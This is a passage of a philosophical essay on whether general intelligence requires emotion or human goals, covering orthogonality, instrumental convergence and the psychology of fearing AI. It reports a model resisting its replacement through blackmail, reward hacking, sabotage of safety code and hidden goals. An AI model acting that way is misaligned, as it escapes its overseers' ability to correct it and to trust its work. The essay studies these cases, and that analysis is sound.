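Researchers also have to show that a pattern does something specifically emotional. For *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) removed emotion patterns from two small models that were classifying tweets as positive or negative. Accuracy fell by 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than when they removed random patterns with an equally large effect on the models' activity. With film reviews, the extra loss was about 0.6 points and not statistically significant. Khan and colleagues conclude that they have not established "a uniquely emotional mechanism".

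### Intelligence without feeling

None of these experiments shows whether a model feels anything, and Anthropic says so. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern would raise the rate of blackmail equally whether the model felt desperate or felt nothing. A functionalist may think that a state that did everything desperation does would be desperation, but no one has shown that the patterns in Claude do all of that.

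Susan Schneider argues in *It May Not Feel Like Anything To Be an Alien* (Nautilus, 2020) that a superintelligence might even lack conscious experience. She points out that people need conscious attention mainly for unfamiliar tasks. A learner driver must concentrate on every gear change, while an experienced driver on a familiar road hardly notices them. A superintelligence that had mastered every subject would always be like the experienced driver, so it might do without consciousness to be more efficient.

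This argument works better for a machine that has nothing left to learn than for an AGI. An AGI has to cope with unfamiliar tasks, and Schneider thinks humans need conscious attention for those. She has not shown that other minds need it too, just as Damasio's patients don't show that other minds need gut feelings. But her efficiency argument gives no reason to expect a machine that is still learning to lack conscious experience.

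It could also turn out that feeling always accompanies a certain kind of processing, and that every general intelligence needs that kind of processing. Every AGI would then feel something, but engineers would not have to add feeling separately. To deny that a fully competent machine is an AGI because it feels nothing, one has to show that such a machine is possible and that feeling is part of the meaning of "intelligence". Seth's argument, if it is right, supports only the first claim.

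### An explorer without fear

Suppose an alien explorer is mapping a canyon on a planet where floods come with little warning. It plans its route very well, while also having to save power and get its samples home. When the ground shakes, as it does before a flood, the explorer stops mapping, works out the fastest way up and takes it. Its attention to other things does not narrow, and it does not become more pessimistic about its chances. Once it is above the water, it resumes mapping where it stopped, and it later enters the next canyon without hesitation.

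The explorer has the interrupting mechanism that Simon's argument requires, but almost nothing else that makes up fear. It would be strange to call it unintelligent because it climbed calmly. Without the mechanism, it would keep mapping until the water reached it. It might still plan brilliantly, but only in a world that didn't change after the plan began, so it would be less general.

A human case comes fairly close to this. In 2011, Justin Feinstein and colleagues described S.M., a woman who had lost her amygdala, a part of the brain important for fear, to a rare disease. When they took her to a shop that sold snakes and spiders and then to a haunted house, she was curious and excited but not afraid. She had other emotions, and nobody doubts that she has general intelligence. Because she lacked fear, she tended to walk into dangerous situations, and she had been threatened with a knife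 and a gun. The explorer is just as fearless, but it notices danger in time and gets out of the way.

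## Whether it must have human goals

The explorer in the canyon is trying to get its samples home, a goal that somebody else presumably chose for it. A person doing the same work might want money or the pleasure of discovery. Applied to goals, the necessity claim is that a machine cannot be an AGI if it wants nothing a person would want, however competent it is. Some critics think a system that only carries out requests has no goals of its own, and that this alone rules out general intelligence.

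### An oracle and a bakery

Chen and colleagues argue in their *Nature* comment, as quoted by Daily Nous, that "intelligence does not require autonomy". They admit that current language models do not form independent goals or act unprompted, and that even coding agents typically wait for a user to give them a task. They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that gives accurate answers only when asked. They think autonomy matters for moral responsibility.

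Will Conner, who also defended the case for a body, finds this reply far too hasty. He thinks it plausible that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in new situations and pursue them adaptively. If so, he argues, language models are not generally intelligent and never could be. The oracle example does not persuade him, because he doubts that a system that only answers questions would have *general* intelligence.

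Whether Conner is right depends on the kind of goal he means. An agent pursues a *final* goal for its own sake and an *instrumental* goal as a means to something else. Suppose a machine runs a bakery for its owner, and the flour supplier goes bankrupt. The machine has to form a new goal, finding flour elsewhere, and drop it if the old supplier reopens. A machine that could not do this would run the bakery badly and would certainly not be an AGI. Even the oracle needs instrumental goals if the questions are hard enough, since proving a theorem often means proving something simpler first.

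None of this requires the machine to choose its final goal. The owner wants to sell bread, and the machine can find flour without deciding that bread is worth selling. Conner's condition is convincing for instrumental goals, but he gives no reason to extend it to final ones.

His claim that language models could never meet the condition also looks doubtful. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra had to work out the goal of each game before it could pursue it. In Anthropic's blackmail test, Claude sometimes tried to prevent its own replacement, though nobody had asked it to. Another commenter on Daily Nous mentioned such experiments as possible cases of agency, and someone replied that chatbots merely produce the sorts of text they have learned from. That may explain where the behaviour comes from, but copied behaviour can still be directed at a goal.

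### Bostrom's thesis

An AGI must therefore pursue goals of some sort, but they might be nothing like ours. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) proposed the *orthogonality thesis*, that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". He pictures intelligence and final goals as orthogonal (perpendicular) axes of a graph, where almost every point represents a possible agent. By "intelligence" he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. This is close to universal intelligence, which measures success at any goal.

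Bostrom thinks we underestimate how strange goals could be because we have met so few kinds of mind. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different to us, but their brains were nearly identical compared with the range of possible minds. He borrows an example from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky about old science-fiction magazine covers that showed a monstrous alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artists apparently assumed that a giant insect would be attracted to a human woman.

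An alien would have evolved, so it would probably care about things like food, injury and its young. Bostrom says an artificial mind need not care about any of them. Its only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, to calculate the digits of pi or to make as many paperclips as possible.

Bostrom writes "more or less" because there are some exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a very complicated goal. A system can be said to have a goal only if the goal is connected to its decisions. A mind that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be stupid will not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom adds that he is describing what is logically possible, and that giving a machine a particular goal may be very hard in practice.

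Bostrom also limits his thesis to intelligence, because some philosophers expect more of a *rational* agent. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, unless they will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom does not dispute that, but says the man could still be excellent at planning, and so highly intelligent.

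### Hume's argument and a chess engine that wants to lose

The best-known support for the thesis comes from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who held that reason serves ends that it does not set. Knowing that a shop sells bread sends you there only if you want some. Applied to machines, the argument has three steps:

1. Greater intelligence gives an agent more accurate beliefs and better plans.
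2. Beliefs and plans do not move an agent to act unless it also wants something.
3. So greater intelligence does not by itself give an agent any particular final goal.

Many philosophers reject the second step because they think some beliefs, such as the belief that an act is cruel, can motivate a person directly. Bostrom replies that his thesis can hold without that step. An agent might have other desires strong enough to override any motivation such beliefs gave it. It might be extremely intelligent without acquiring those beliefs. Or its mind might be so alien that it contained nothing much like a belief or a desire.

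A chess engine shows how separate the two axes can be. A simple engine considers its possible moves and the opponent's replies, and gives each resulting position a score, with higher scores for positions nearer to winning. It assumes that the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the engine, and picks the move with the best guaranteed score. Now suppose a programmer puts a minus sign in front of every score. In this small example, the engine has two moves and the opponent has two replies to each:

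| Engine's move | Scores after the two replies | Guaranteed score | Guaranteed score with signs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 or +1 | **+1** | −3 |
| B | −2 or −5 | −5 | **+2** |

The original engine plays A and the reversed engine plays B. The reversed engine runs the same search to the same depth, but it now searches for moves that lead to its own defeat, assuming that its opponent will try to prevent this. Losing this way takes skill, as it does in the chess problems called selfmates, where White has to force an unwilling Black to deliver checkmate.

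Goals and intelligence are harder to separate in engines that learn. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned which moves to consider by playing to win against itself. If someone reversed only its scores, it would still consider the winning moves first, and it would need more training to lose well. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects more generally that perception, learning and reasoning evolved to help organisms survive, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs. On this view, intelligence is never free of values, and strictly separating the two is unrealistic.

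This is a fair description of how animals came to be intelligent, but the more general an intelligence is, the less its origin restricts its use. Human intelligence evolved because it helped our ancestors leave more descendants, but people have used it to invent contraceptives. Knowledge of chemistry also helps a poisoner as much as a pharmacist.

### What is possible and what is likely

People often draw more from the orthogonality thesis than Bostrom's arguments support. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates three claims that share the name:

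- **Possibility:** hardly any pairing of high intelligence with a final goal is impossible.
- **Likelihood:** there is a substantial chance that advanced AI will have goals that are bad for people.
- **Independence:** knowing how intelligent an agent is gives you almost no information about its goals.

The post argues that Bostrom's case for the orthogonality thesis shows only that a given pairing of intelligence and goals is possible, not that it is common. A person could in principle memorise the telephone directory for pleasure, but hardly anyone does. In a small poll for the post, 14 of 16 people took the thesis to mean that intelligence and goals have no relationship, or an extremely weak one. When the wording changed, 10 of 13 chose answers about possibility, so the first result may reflect the poll's wording more than how readers understand the thesis.

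Intelligence and human-friendly goals could well go together in practice. Most developers want their machines to have such goals, and the post suggests that this may be no harder than giving them other goals. Copying evolved brains might be the easiest route to AGI, and the copies would probably inherit some of our motives. It might also be impossible to predict social behaviour well without some real sense of social responsibility. The philosopher Peter Railton has similarly suggested that learning to respond to moral considerations may be hard to separate from learning to respond to the world in general. If he is right, engineers could not easily remove a machine's moral sensitivity without damaging the rest of its intelligence.

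Stuart Armstrong tried to strengthen the case for this possibility in *Arguing orthogonality, published form*. He first argues that superintelligent agents, which far exceed people at nearly everything, could exist with essentially any goal, both as theoretical ideals such as AIXI and as physical machines. He then argues that if people can build a human-level AI, they can build one with any of an extremely broad range of goals. Finally, he extends this to any superintelligence that people could build directly or through other machines. His conclusion is about what people could build, and he doesn't estimate how likely they are to build it.

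The claim that an AGI must have human goals concerns what could count as an AGI, so it is false if even one fully competent machine could have a goal that no human shares. Developers and governments also need to know how likely such a machine is, but that does not affect what the term means. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) observes that most working definitions define AGI by capability and leave open which goals a system pursues.

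### Would it see that its goal was worthless?

The argument so far depends on Bostrom's use of "intelligence" for skill at reaching goals. Someone might answer that a machine that spent eternity counting sand would be missing something that any real intelligence could see, namely that counting sand is not worth an eternity. For this to refute the orthogonality thesis, according to Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, three things must all be true:

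- There are objective moral truths (*moral realism*).
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can find out what they are.
- Any such agent that knows them will act on them (a strong form of *moral internalism*).

Häggström calls the combination a "tall order". *Against Coercion* (2026) is more hopeful, arguing that if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, there is a decent chance that humans and AI will come to share them. On this view, an AI that was a genuine moral agent would follow them whatever its designers wanted. *The domain of orthogonality* argues against Bostrom that if moral truths motivate anyone who grasps them, a large part of his graph must be empty.

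Bostrom answers that a machine might plan perfectly and still lack some other faculty that it would need to grasp moral facts fully. This preserves his thesis, but it requires him to admit that a mind can be superintelligent in his sense and still be unable to grasp a whole class of truths. Some readers will think such a mind falls short of *general* intelligence.

The philosopher Leonard Dung gives a better answer in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*. A professor of ethics might give excellent moral advice and publish good papers but feel no inclination to behave morally. Strong internalists don't deny that such a person could exist, but they say she isn't sincerely judging that anything is wrong, since a sincere moral judgement would motivate her. Internalism is therefore a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. A machine could likewise pass every examination in ethics and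 still turn people into paperclips, and internalists would only deny that it had made moral judgements.

Surveys also give little support to the view that moral realism and internalism are both true. Dung reports that in 2020 about 65 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41 per cent towards internalism. The share who accept both is probably smaller than these figures suggest, since realists are, Dung thinks, more likely than others to reject internalism.

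Even if an AGI discovered objective moral truths and adopted them as its goals, those goals would not be the same as human ones. Morality does not require most of what people want, such as a promotion or a win for their football team. Objective morality might not favour us at all. Häggström recalls Bostrom's example of a universe where only the total amount of pleasure matters morally. A machine that discovered this would have a reason to convert all available matter, including our brains, into whatever produces pleasure most efficiently.

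### Müller and Cannon's two senses of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object to a common argument that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, without relying openly on moral truth. They reconstruct the argument from two premises. The first is that such AI is realistic and would escape our control, and the second, orthogonality, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They accept both premises but say that "intelligence" means something different in each. To escape our control, a machine needs *general* intelligence, like ours but greater. Orthogonality holds for *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal. People can reflect on their goals and revise them, so a machine with greater general intelligence should be able to as well.

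Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary descendant of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. People who fear such a program expect it to realise that it can't win if somebody turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. But they never expect it to realise that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary. An adult playing chess with a small child can step back from the game, see that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can step back far enough to think about banks would stop before it thought about its goal.

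Häggström replies that the machine can think about its goal but will probably keep it. Suppose a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible considers preserving ecosystems instead. It would compare the two goals by the number of paperclips each leads to. Switching would lead to fewer, so it doesn't switch. The machine could also consider the idea that promises are worth keeping for their own sake, but by its own standard this is false. A more intelligent machine would be better at rejecting this idea, just as it would be better at rejecting the claim that the moon is made of green cheese.

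There are exceptions, where a machine has reason to change its goal. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful machine threatens to destroy the paperclip-maker unless it adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal, and offers it 10^17 paperclips in return. The paperclip-maker agrees because doing so gets it the most paperclips.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine could not outgrow its concern with paperclips. Häggström answered that if it did, paperclips had never been its final goal. Its goal must have been to make paperclips only until it found something worthier. He later admitted that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that an intelligent agent can have a fixed final goal. *Bostrom on superintelligence 1* (2014) notes that Bostrom makes a similar assumption when he answers his critics, though his argument requires only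 that someone *could* build a machine with such a goal.

Humans are an awkward case for Häggström, because we seem to change our final goals. Bostrom mentions people who don't much like children but decide to have one, knowing they will come to love it for its own sake. Häggström suggests we are flexible because we don't know clearly what we want. Dung points out that some of our drives, such as the drive to breathe, hardly change, and that machines may differ from us here anyway.

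Müller and Cannon are right that people use "intelligence" in both senses, and weighing one aim against another is a large part of what we call good judgement. *Architectural Wisdom* uses "intelligence" for pursuing a goal well and "wisdom" for asking whether the goal is worth pursuing. One could instead make such reflection a condition of general intelligence. But a machine whose goal is counting sand could meet that condition by comparing its goal with every alternative, and still decide to keep counting. For the condition to imply human goals, Müller and Cannon would need to show that reflection always leads to them, which they don't try to do.

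### Understanding a wish without sharing it

A more popular objection is that the paperclip story makes no sense. In the story, someone asks a machine for paperclips, and it turns the whole planet into paperclips. Even a child would know that the person didn't mean this, so a machine that took the request so literally would seem stupid. Müller and Cannon quote the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's summary of the puzzle, that people fear superintelligent machines will be "too dumb to possess common sense".

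The objection succeeds against the version of the story in which the machine was trying to do what the person wanted and misread the request this badly. Such a machine would lack an ability that nearly all people have, which counts against calling it an AGI. Current systems are already much better at understanding requests. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that we can't assume a superintelligence would take instructions so crudely, given how well language models already understand morality and what people mean.

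In another version, the machine understands the request perfectly but has a different goal. A tax lawyer may know exactly what parliament meant a law to do and use that knowledge to help her client get round it. Dung's professor of ethics likewise understands morality without caring about it.

*SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) challenges Bostrom's thesis with evidence from science fiction. It used a language model to classify why fictional machines make bad decisions. The most common reason was misinterpreted instructions, at 14.8 per cent, while lack of empathy accounted for only 0.5 per cent. The paper argues that real systems gain common sense as they approach general intelligence, which makes the paperclip scenario unlikely. This is a good reason to expect fewer misunderstandings than novelists do, but it has little bearing on the thesis. Bostrom never claimed that intelligent machines would lack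 common sense, and a machine needs plenty of it to get away with something its owner would forbid.

### Different ends, similar means

Machines with very different final goals might still behave alike. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would tend to have certain "basic drives", whatever their designers had built them to do. Bostrom developed this into the *instrumental convergence thesis*, that some instrumental goals are useful for such a wide range of final goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He gives five examples:

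| Instrumental goal | How it would help a machine that calculates pi |
|---|---|
| Staying in existence | If somebody switches it off, it finds no more digits |
| Keeping its final goal | If it comes to prefer poetry, it will stop calculating |
| Becoming more intelligent | It may discover a faster method |
| Better technology | Faster computers produce more digits |
| More resources | More computers and electricity produce more digits |

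Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that the machine feels and might resist. People file tax returns to avoid trouble that would interfere with nearly everything else they want, and nobody thinks they have a drive to do it. A machine could likewise seek electricity only because it needs power to achieve its other goals, without feeling any urge.

The thesis has many exceptions. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt, which swims as a larva until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain. An agent might also change its final goal so that others will trust it to keep a bargain. And if powerful rivals have already taken most of the resources, trying to get more may not be worth the effort.

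An agent with a modest goal may not behave modestly. A machine that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips could finish them and then use any spare resources to keep recounting them, since each check makes it slightly more certain. It would stop only if checking had a downside or if it had something better to do. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) concludes from instrumental convergence and orthogonality that, if agents with most possible final goals tend to seek power, then before releasing a new system we should not be *extremely* confident that it won't, which is a much weaker claim than that it will.

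Instrumental convergence also weakens an argument for human-like goals. A machine may guard its power supply and save for the future without sharing our final goals, so this familiar behaviour is poor evidence that it shares them. Someone saving for a house and a machine buying computers to calculate pi both need resources, but they may have nothing else in common. Familiar behaviour does make a strange mind easier to understand, because we can often make sense of what it is doing before we know its final goals.

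### Where trained models get their goals

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. The model first learns to predict enormous amounts of text, nearly all of it written by people. Developers then use *reinforcement learning*, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score. Goals that come mainly from the text should be recognisably human, though not necessarily good, whereas goals that come mainly from the scores could be almost anything someone chose to reward.

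Dung thinks reinforcement learning supports the orthogonality thesis, because developers can train a system to excel at maximising almost any score they choose. In a boat-racing game, a program that OpenAI trained in 2016 learned to circle endlessly and hit the same targets, because this earned more points than finishing the race. Dung leaves open whether such a wide variety of scores could also produce general competence. Perhaps only some kinds of reward will teach a system to cope with the full range of real tasks, and those rewards might restrict its goals.

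A high score does not show which goal a system has learned. Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained a program on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the right end. It had been rewarded for reaching the coin but had apparently learned to head right, because heading right had always led to the coin during training.

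Two experiments from 2025 suggest that human text affects what a language model learns from its later training. Jan Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The model then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to programming. On a selected set of questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were hostile or harmful, and some said that AI should enslave humans. This did not happen when the training examples contained the same code but the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The model had apparently learned what sort of character would deceive a user, and it knew about such characters from human writing.

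Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then used reinforcement learning on tasks where the cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When they asked it to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of cases. When they instead told the model during training that cheating was acceptable on these tasks, it still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared.

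Both versions of the model earned rewards for cheating, so reward alone can't explain why they turned out so differently. The difference also depended on what cheating meant in each case, which the model presumably learned from human writing. Text and reward therefore seem to shape a model's goals together. But the researchers set out to produce bad behaviour, so their results are better evidence of how goals can spread than of how common such goals are.

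Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported on AI agents that attacked a real company during a test. Their main aim seemed to be to understand how the test's scorer worked. It is often unclear whether such an aim is final or instrumental. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* adds that advanced systems are hard to interpret, and that one with unwanted goals might have a reason to hide them.

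All this makes it fairly likely that the first AGIs, if they learn from human writing as today's models do, will have goals we recognise, along with some odd ones that their training happened to reward. A system that learned mostly from rewards, with little human text, would be harder to predict. But even if every AGI cared about roughly what people care about, that would be a result of how developers made them, and a system with other goals could still be an AGI. Similarly, publishers printed every novel on paper for centuries, but the meaning of "novel" did not have to change to include e-books.

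## Whether fear of AI is fear of non-human minds

If an AGI can have goals that no person shares, people may one day live alongside capable minds quite unlike their own. Many find this alarming, but several writers think the alarm is mainly suspicion of unfamiliar minds, and some of them conclude that we should overcome it. The same suspicion might also lead people to insist that a machine cannot really be intelligent unless it resembles us.

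### Levin's argument

The biologist Michael Levin, in *Why We Fear Diverse Intelligence Like AI* (2024), defended an earlier essay that had placed humans and AI in a single space of possible minds. Many readers had disliked the idea, and he tried to explain why. His reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. People want a sharp line between real minds and mere machines. They used to draw it by asking what a thing looks like, what it consists of and whether somebody built it.
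2. Science has blurred the line. Every person was once a single cell, and engineers can combine living tissue with machinery in ways that fit neither category.
3. Many people go on defending the line although they cannot say what living things have that machines must lack.
4. So something other than reasons explains their resistance, and the likeliest explanation is insecurity.
5. Unease about AI is one case of this resistance.

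The insecurity takes two forms. People feel that their own intelligence will be worth less if too many other things have it. They also feel that love and concern are limited, so they save them for beings like themselves, an attitude Levin calls "only love your own kind". He gives the example of the film *Ex Machina*, whose main character cuts himself to check that he is not a robot. If the character found cogs under his skin, he would think less of himself. Levin says the character should conclude that cogs can make a mind, because he already knows that he has one.

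Levin's subject is broader than AI. He says the earlier essay was about every kind of being unlike us, including cells, cyborgs and aliens, and "really not about AI at all". He thinks it is too early to say where any particular AI belongs among them. He mainly criticizes people who announce what machines can never be. He worries that the public will use such announcements to justify cruelty, as people have often used the claim that "they are not like us". He says little about whether AI could cause a catastrophe, beyond dismissing "facile stories" of what could go wrong.

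The fourth step is the weak one. Levin doubts that anybody consciously thinks this way, and he offers no test that would show they do so unconsciously. He also finds it significant that his view annoys both those who think living things are machines and those who deny it, although the two camps agree on little else. But they may reject his view for different reasons. John Searle and Anil Seth have argued that a computer might lack something a living brain has. Even if they are wrong, someone can be persuaded by their arguments without being insecure.

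### Heads in the sand

Alan Turing (1950) had made a similar diagnosis in his paper on the imitation game. He listed a "Heads in the Sand" objection, that it would be dreadful if machines could think, so we should hope and believe that they can't. People seldom put it so openly, he wrote, but he thought the feeling affected most of us because we like to believe that humans are superior to the rest of creation. He expected it to be especially strong among intellectuals, who value thinking more highly than other people do. He did not think the argument worth refuting and suggested consolation instead.

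Chen and colleagues revived the phrase when they argued in *Nature* that AGI had already arrived. Johnson reports that they think some people fervently deny that machines are intelligent because they fear the upheaval that would follow. One of the four, Mikhail Belkin, compares this to Copernicus removing humans from the centre of the universe and Darwin removing them from a privileged place in nature.

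The objection that machines can't think because the consequences would be dreadful is bad reasoning, since something dreadful can still be true. It is also an odd explanation of the fear that AI will destroy or overpower us. Someone who believes machines can't think has no reason to expect one to outwit him, so the belief should make him calmer. People who worry about catastrophe generally assume that machines can be highly intelligent. Turing himself thought the dread had some basis. In a 1951 lecture, he said that once machines had started to think, we should expect them to take control at some stage.

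So Turing and Levin are mostly explaining why people deny that machines have minds. Even if they are right, we still need a different explanation for people who believe in machine minds and fear them.

### Fear of our descendants

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, does offer an explanation of that second fear. In his 2023 Quillette article *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, he responded to a petition for a six-month pause in AI research and to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's call for an indefinite shutdown. He accused people with such fears of "othering" AI, or marking a group as dangerously different to exclude or dominate it. He attributed this partly to prejudice against the idea of a metal mind and partly to fear of change, made worse by our ignorance of what future AI will be like.

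Hanson described the mechanism in a blog post, *Defy Your Neck-Hairs*. We are warier of creatures the more they differ from us, and in extreme cases the hair on the back of the neck stands up. This wariness usually makes sense, because unfamiliar creatures are harder to predict. Evolution has also made us favour our children and grandchildren, even though they often differ from us more than our friends do. But hardly any of our ancestors could help a descendant ten generations away, so we never evolved to favour distant descendants. Hanson thinks our wariness of AI systems is misplaced because they are our descendants, since they will inherit our humour, stories, markets and law.

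A reader replied to the post that evolution also gave us instincts against predators, parasites and hostile tribes. If advanced AI behaves more like a predator than like a grateful descendant, the fear will be warranted. The reader thought AI was very unlikely to fit the description of a descendant. Hanson's evolutionary account explains why we have both sets of instincts but not which set suits AI, so it cannot settle whether he or the reader is right.

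Hanson's evidence for the mechanism comes mostly from about a dozen recorded conversations with people who had thought about AI risk. In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, he reports that those who worried most tended to expect AI systems to be more selfish and deceptive than humans, to change faster and to be better at plotting together. They also tended to think that goodwill does much to keep the peace among people, whereas Hanson credits law and competition. He argues that these correlations would be puzzling without a single underlying cause, which he takes to be partiality towards humans.

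A difference of opinion about the facts could produce the same pattern. Someone convinced that training gives developers little control over a machine's goals will probably also expect machines to be more selfish than people and more likely to deceive them, and will worry more as a result. Hanson admits that seeing differences can lead to partiality, just as partiality can lead people to see differences. A dozen conversations with people he had invited cannot show which comes first.

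He does not regard every fear of AI as prejudice. In his Quillette essay, he takes seriously the possibility that AI will suddenly take most jobs. Those who own AI, or the hardware, energy and land it needs, would grow rich while nearly everybody else could no longer earn a living. He suggests insurance that would pay out if this happened. He also accepts that AI systems might band together to kill people and seize their property, but says that working adults could do the same to pensioners today. He thinks the law and the worry that they might be the next victims deter those adults more than affection does.

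### Explaining a fear and showing that it is baseless

Even if people fear AI because its mind is unlike theirs, it does not follow that their fear is unwarranted. What makes someone afraid of a thing does not determine how dangerous the thing is.

Quillette's *Irrational AI-nxiety* gives the example of visitors to the glass walkway over the Grand Canyon, who get sweaty palms although they are quite safe, because the human mind evolved in a world without safe glass walkways. The same evolved fear makes palms sweat at the unfenced edge of the canyon a short distance away, where it is sensible. To tell whether the fear is warranted on the walkway, one has to find out whether the glass will hold, and knowing how the fear evolved doesn't help with that.

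The origin of a fear can still matter in a more limited way. If people would be just as alarmed whether or not AI was dangerous, their alarm is not evidence of danger, however many of them feel it. Someone with no other reason to worry should worry less on learning this. But many people who fear AI give other reasons, such as the difficulty of knowing which goal a trained system has learned. The psychology of the people who make these arguments doesn't affect how strong the arguments are.

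In *The real reason we're afraid of robots*, a Los Angeles Times essay, the psychologist Iris Berent argues that we instinctively treat mind and matter as entirely different. We are astonished when a ball starts rolling by itself, but not when a person gets up and walks to the fridge. A machine that appears to think combines mind and matter. This disturbs us, she argues, and we then mistake our discomfort for a threat. She points to old stories of man-made creatures that rebel, such as Frankenstein's monster and the golem, a clay figure brought to life by magic.

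Berent concedes that none of this proves a robot rebellion impossible. She thought doomsday was nowhere in sight because AI was still stupid. When asked for restaurants that were not McDonald's, for example, Apple's assistant Siri listed branches of McDonald's. That argument was relevant, but it is now out of date because current language models handle such requests easily. Her account of our instincts may still be true, but it gives us no further reason for calm now that the machines have improved.

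### What unsettles people in experiments

Psychologists have approached the causal claim through the *uncanny valley*, an idea the roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed in 1970. He thought people would like robots more as the robots looked more human, until they looked almost human and became creepy.

Gray and Wegner (2012), in *Feeling robots and human zombies*, asked whether machines seem creepy because of the kind of mind people see in them. They separated *agency*, the capacity to plan and act, from *experience*, the capacity to feel. In their first experiment, they showed people at underground stations and in university dining halls a 12-second film of a robot called Kaspar. Some saw its lifelike face, while others saw only the wiring at its back. People who saw the face were more uneasy, averaging 1.77 on a scale from 1 to 5, against 1.32 for those who saw the wiring. They also rated Kaspar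 as more capable of feeling, but no more capable of planning.

The next two experiments removed the robot's appearance as a factor. In one, 45 people read about a supercomputer. In the other, 44 people saw a picture of a man and read a description of his mind.

| What people read | Average unease (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| A computer that is very powerful but otherwise normal | 1.22 |
| A computer that can plan ahead and control itself | 1.36 |
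| A computer that can feel hunger, fear and other emotions | **3.27** |
| A man who is quite normal | 1.88 |
| A man who cannot plan or set goals | 1.98 |
| A man who cannot feel pain, pleasure or fear | **2.88** |

Gray and Wegner conclude that people are happy for machines to do things but not to feel things. They caution that they used only a few examples and that other causes, such as odd facial features, contribute to the uncanny valley. They also note that even monkeys are susceptible to it, which suggests that it does not always depend on ideas about minds.

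Stein and Ohler (2017), in *Venturing into the uncanny valley of mind*, used virtual reality to show 92 people a recorded conversation between two digital characters. According to ZME Science, the characters complained about the heat, the woman said she was annoyed with a friend who was late, and the man sympathised. Everyone watched the same scene, but the researchers told different groups that the characters were controlled by either people or computers, and that the conversation was either scripted or spontaneous. Those who believed that two computers were talking spontaneously found the scene eeriest. Their ratings of how human or attractive the characters looked did not differ significantly from those of the other groups, so they were apparently disturbed by the idea of a machine that sympathised of its own accord.

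These results do not fit Hanson's version of the causal claim very well. If wariness increased with difference, people should find a computer with emotions less disturbing than one that can plan but not feel, because it is more like us. Gray and Wegner found the reverse. Their explanation is that people become uneasy when a machine seems to feel or a human seems not to, because both violate their expectations.

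Levin's version fits the experiments better. Someone who wants a firm line between people and machines should be most bothered when a machine crosses it, and many people seem to draw that line at feeling. Stein and Ohler suggest that the unease may be connected to the view that human-like machines threaten what makes humans special. But people can also be uneasy simply because something breaks their expectations. A talking dog, for example, would startle most people without making them think less of themselves. Neither experiment establishes whether the unease came from a threat to human specialness or from a broken expectation.

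None of the machines in these experiments posed any danger, so the results may have little to do with fear of catastrophe. People with that fear worry about what a machine could plan and do, whether or not it feels anything. Yet the ability to plan hardly disturbed anyone in Gray and Wegner's experiment, though it had more effect in four online experiments by Appel, Izydorczyk and colleagues (2020). Their participants found robots that could plan eerier than robots that were mere tools, but less eerie than robots that could feel. Creepiness is also different from danger, since a charming voice could make a dangerous machine seem less creepy.

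### What people say they fear

Surveys provide more direct, if cruder, evidence. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 American adults in August 2025, 71 per cent were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, and 77 per cent worried that somebody could use it to stir up political chaos. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 56 per cent of American adults were very or extremely concerned about job losses, compared with 25 per cent of AI experts.

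Neither of these fears depends on the machine having a strange mind. A translator who loses her job to a program is in much the same position as one who loses it to a cheaper translator abroad, and she would still be out of work if the program thought exactly as she does. Someone who spreads a forged recording of a politician before an election has ordinary human motives. The gap between the public and the experts could mean that unfamiliarity causes fear, as Hanson would expect, or that AI experts feel more secure in their jobs.

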